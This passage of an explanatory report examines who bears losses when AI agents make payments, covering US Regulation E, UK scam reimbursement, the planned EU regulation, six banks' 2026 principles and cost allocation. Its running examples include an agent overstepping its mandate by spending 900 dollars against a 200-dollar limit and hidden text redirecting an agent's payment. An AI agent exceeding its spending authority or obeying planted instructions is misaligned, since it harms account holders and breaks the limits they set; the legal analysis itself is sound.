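- The bank has to investigate a reported error. It normally has ten business days, or 45 days if it provisionally credits the account in the meantime.
- The 50-dollar cap on unauthorised credit card use still applies.

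These protections help less with the 900-dollar chair, because that dispute is about whether the payment was unauthorised. On that question, the banks' terms mostly repeat Regulation E's existing rules on people who borrow a login.

The National Law Review suggests that offering an official connection for agents would strengthen a bank's argument that sharing a password was unreasonable. That argument may not help much under Regulation E, since under its commentary a consumer's negligence can't increase their liability. A customer who writes a PIN on their card has the same protection against a thief as anyone else. The review also advises banks to show the new terms when a customer is likely to be connecting an agent, partly because US law prohibits unfair and deceptive practices. A clause deep in a long agreement is easier to challenge on those grounds.

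### Reimbursement in the UK

The UK has gone much further than the US in refunding people who approve a payment to a fraudster. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of these authorised push payment scams, up to 85,000 pounds per claim. The rules cover payments between UK accounts made through Faster Payments or CHAPS, the system for large same-day transfers. Consumers, very small businesses and small charities can all claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The victim's bank may deduct up to 100 pounds, and it can refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent and not vulnerable.

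If the design studio were a qualifying business in London and a fraudster posing as its printer tricked the owner into paying £480, the studio would normally get back at least £380.

In the rules' first nine months, victims recovered about 88% of the money lost in claims the rules covered, according to the Payment Systems Regulator. In 2023, when reimbursement was mostly voluntary, victims recovered 67% of scam losses overall. The two figures cover different sets of payments, so the difference doesn't precisely measure the rules' effect. Frontier Economics found a 21% fall in scam losses, but payment holds began in the same month as the rules, so the rules may not account for all of it.

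The UK scam reimbursement scheme protects people whom a fraudster has deceived. If hidden text deceives only the agent, it isn't clear whether the account holder counts as a victim. The account holder could claim that the payment was unauthorised. UK law generally requires a refund for unauthorised payments, with the customer bearing at most 35 pounds. But the bank might reply that the account holder consented to the agent's payments in advance, or was grossly negligent in sharing a password. If the agent misreads 480 as 4,800, the scheme doesn't reimburse the loss because there is no fraudster.

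### The EU's planned regulation

EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, but it is not yet law. It would entitle a narrower group of scam victims to refunds than the UK rules do. A bank would have to refund a consumer tricked by a fraudster impersonating the bank, if the consumer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. A consumer tricked by someone posing as a printing company would not qualify for that refund. Banks would also be liable in some cases where they neglect fraud prevention, and online platforms may have to compensate banks if the platforms leave up fraudulent content after someone reports it.

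No court has applied either set of rules to an agent. The entries below are therefore a reading of how they might work.

| What went wrong | UK | EU, under the planned regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread an amount | No scam refund | No scam refund |
| Hidden text redirected the agent | Unclear whether this is a scam on the account holder or an unauthorised payment | Unclear whether the payment is unauthorised |
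| The agent exceeded its mandate | Depends on whether the account holder's consent covered the payment | The same |
| A fraudster posing as a supplier deceived the owner | Refund, usually | No impersonation refund; the bank may be liable if it ignored signs of fraud |
| A fraudster posing as the bank deceived the owner | Refund, usually | Refund for consumers |

Scam refunds help most in the last two cases, where an agent makes little difference. The hard cases all depend on what counts as consent when a person has approved a mandate but not each payment. According to Clifford Chance, participants saw no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent as such, but thought a well-scoped mandate would resolve many later liability questions.

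### What six banks proposed in September 2026

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published joint principles for agentic commerce. PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026) reports that the banks want secure transactions, and want customers and merchants to have choice, control and flexibility in how they pay and get paid. The banks warn that some providers may steer agents towards payment methods with weaker safeguards, and that criminals may impersonate agents or merchants.

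They consider the current allocation of liability unclear and inefficient, and they object that dispute processes leave out some of the companies involved. In a card dispute over the 900-dollar chair, the cardholder, the shop and their banks all take part, but the company whose agent ignored the limit may not. Banks have an interest in bringing that company in, since it could then share the cost, but they are right that it may have the best record of what went wrong.

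The principles are not binding. A working dispute process would also need the agent makers' agreement, and none of the six signatories makes agents.

### Who pays for better controls

A company has more reason to pay for a control if it bears the losses that the control prevents. Suppose a better payee check would cost a bank 1 million dollars a year and prevent 3 million in losses from harmful payments by agents. Society would gain 2 million. But if customers bear all the losses, the bank spends 1 million and saves nothing. If the bank bears half, it saves 1.5 million, which is more than the check costs. Customers can't buy the check because it depends on the bank's data about other accounts.

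Regulators and courts have previously placed losses on the party best able to avoid them. Security Boulevard's *See No Evil* (2024) argues that this is the main reason US banks remained liable for cash-machine fraud, and that banks became less willing to pay as online fraud grew. It describes a lawsuit in which New York's attorney general alleged that Citibank staff told fraud victims to sign a letter releasing the bank from liability before it would try to recover their money.

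If banks bore every loss, customers would have little reason to write a narrow mandate or read a confirmation, and banks might refuse agents altogether. Uncertainty about liability has already led Bank of America to limit them. Participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable worried that regulators have authority only over financial firms, which would then bear the costs while technology companies stayed outside the rules.

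It would make more sense to place each loss with whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. A bank would pay if it let through a payment above a limit in its own records. The agent's provider would pay if it recorded a limit of 200 dollars and its software spent 900. An owner who signed a mandate for "anything useful, up to 5,000 dollars" would pay for a useless purchase. Visa's requirement that providers enforce what the user delegated is consistent with this approach. The approach depends on good records, and it doesn't settle who pays when an outsider manipulates an agent into making a payment that stays within every limit.

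Even a company that isn't liable for losses has a reason to invest in safeguards, because it has to win customers' trust. In a PYMNTS survey, only 24% of consumers were willing to let an agent both shop and pay. American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* describes the broker Robinhood's accounts for agents, which have a separate balance, hard spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off, even though Robinhood's terms put all the risk of the agent's orders on the user.

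Some participants in the Clifford Chance roundtable suggested requiring insurance for larger transactions. Insurers could also reward careful owners, for example by charging the studio less if its bank enforces an allowlist and a monthly limit. But to set the discount, they would need to know how often agents lose money with and without those controls, and hardly anyone has published such figures.
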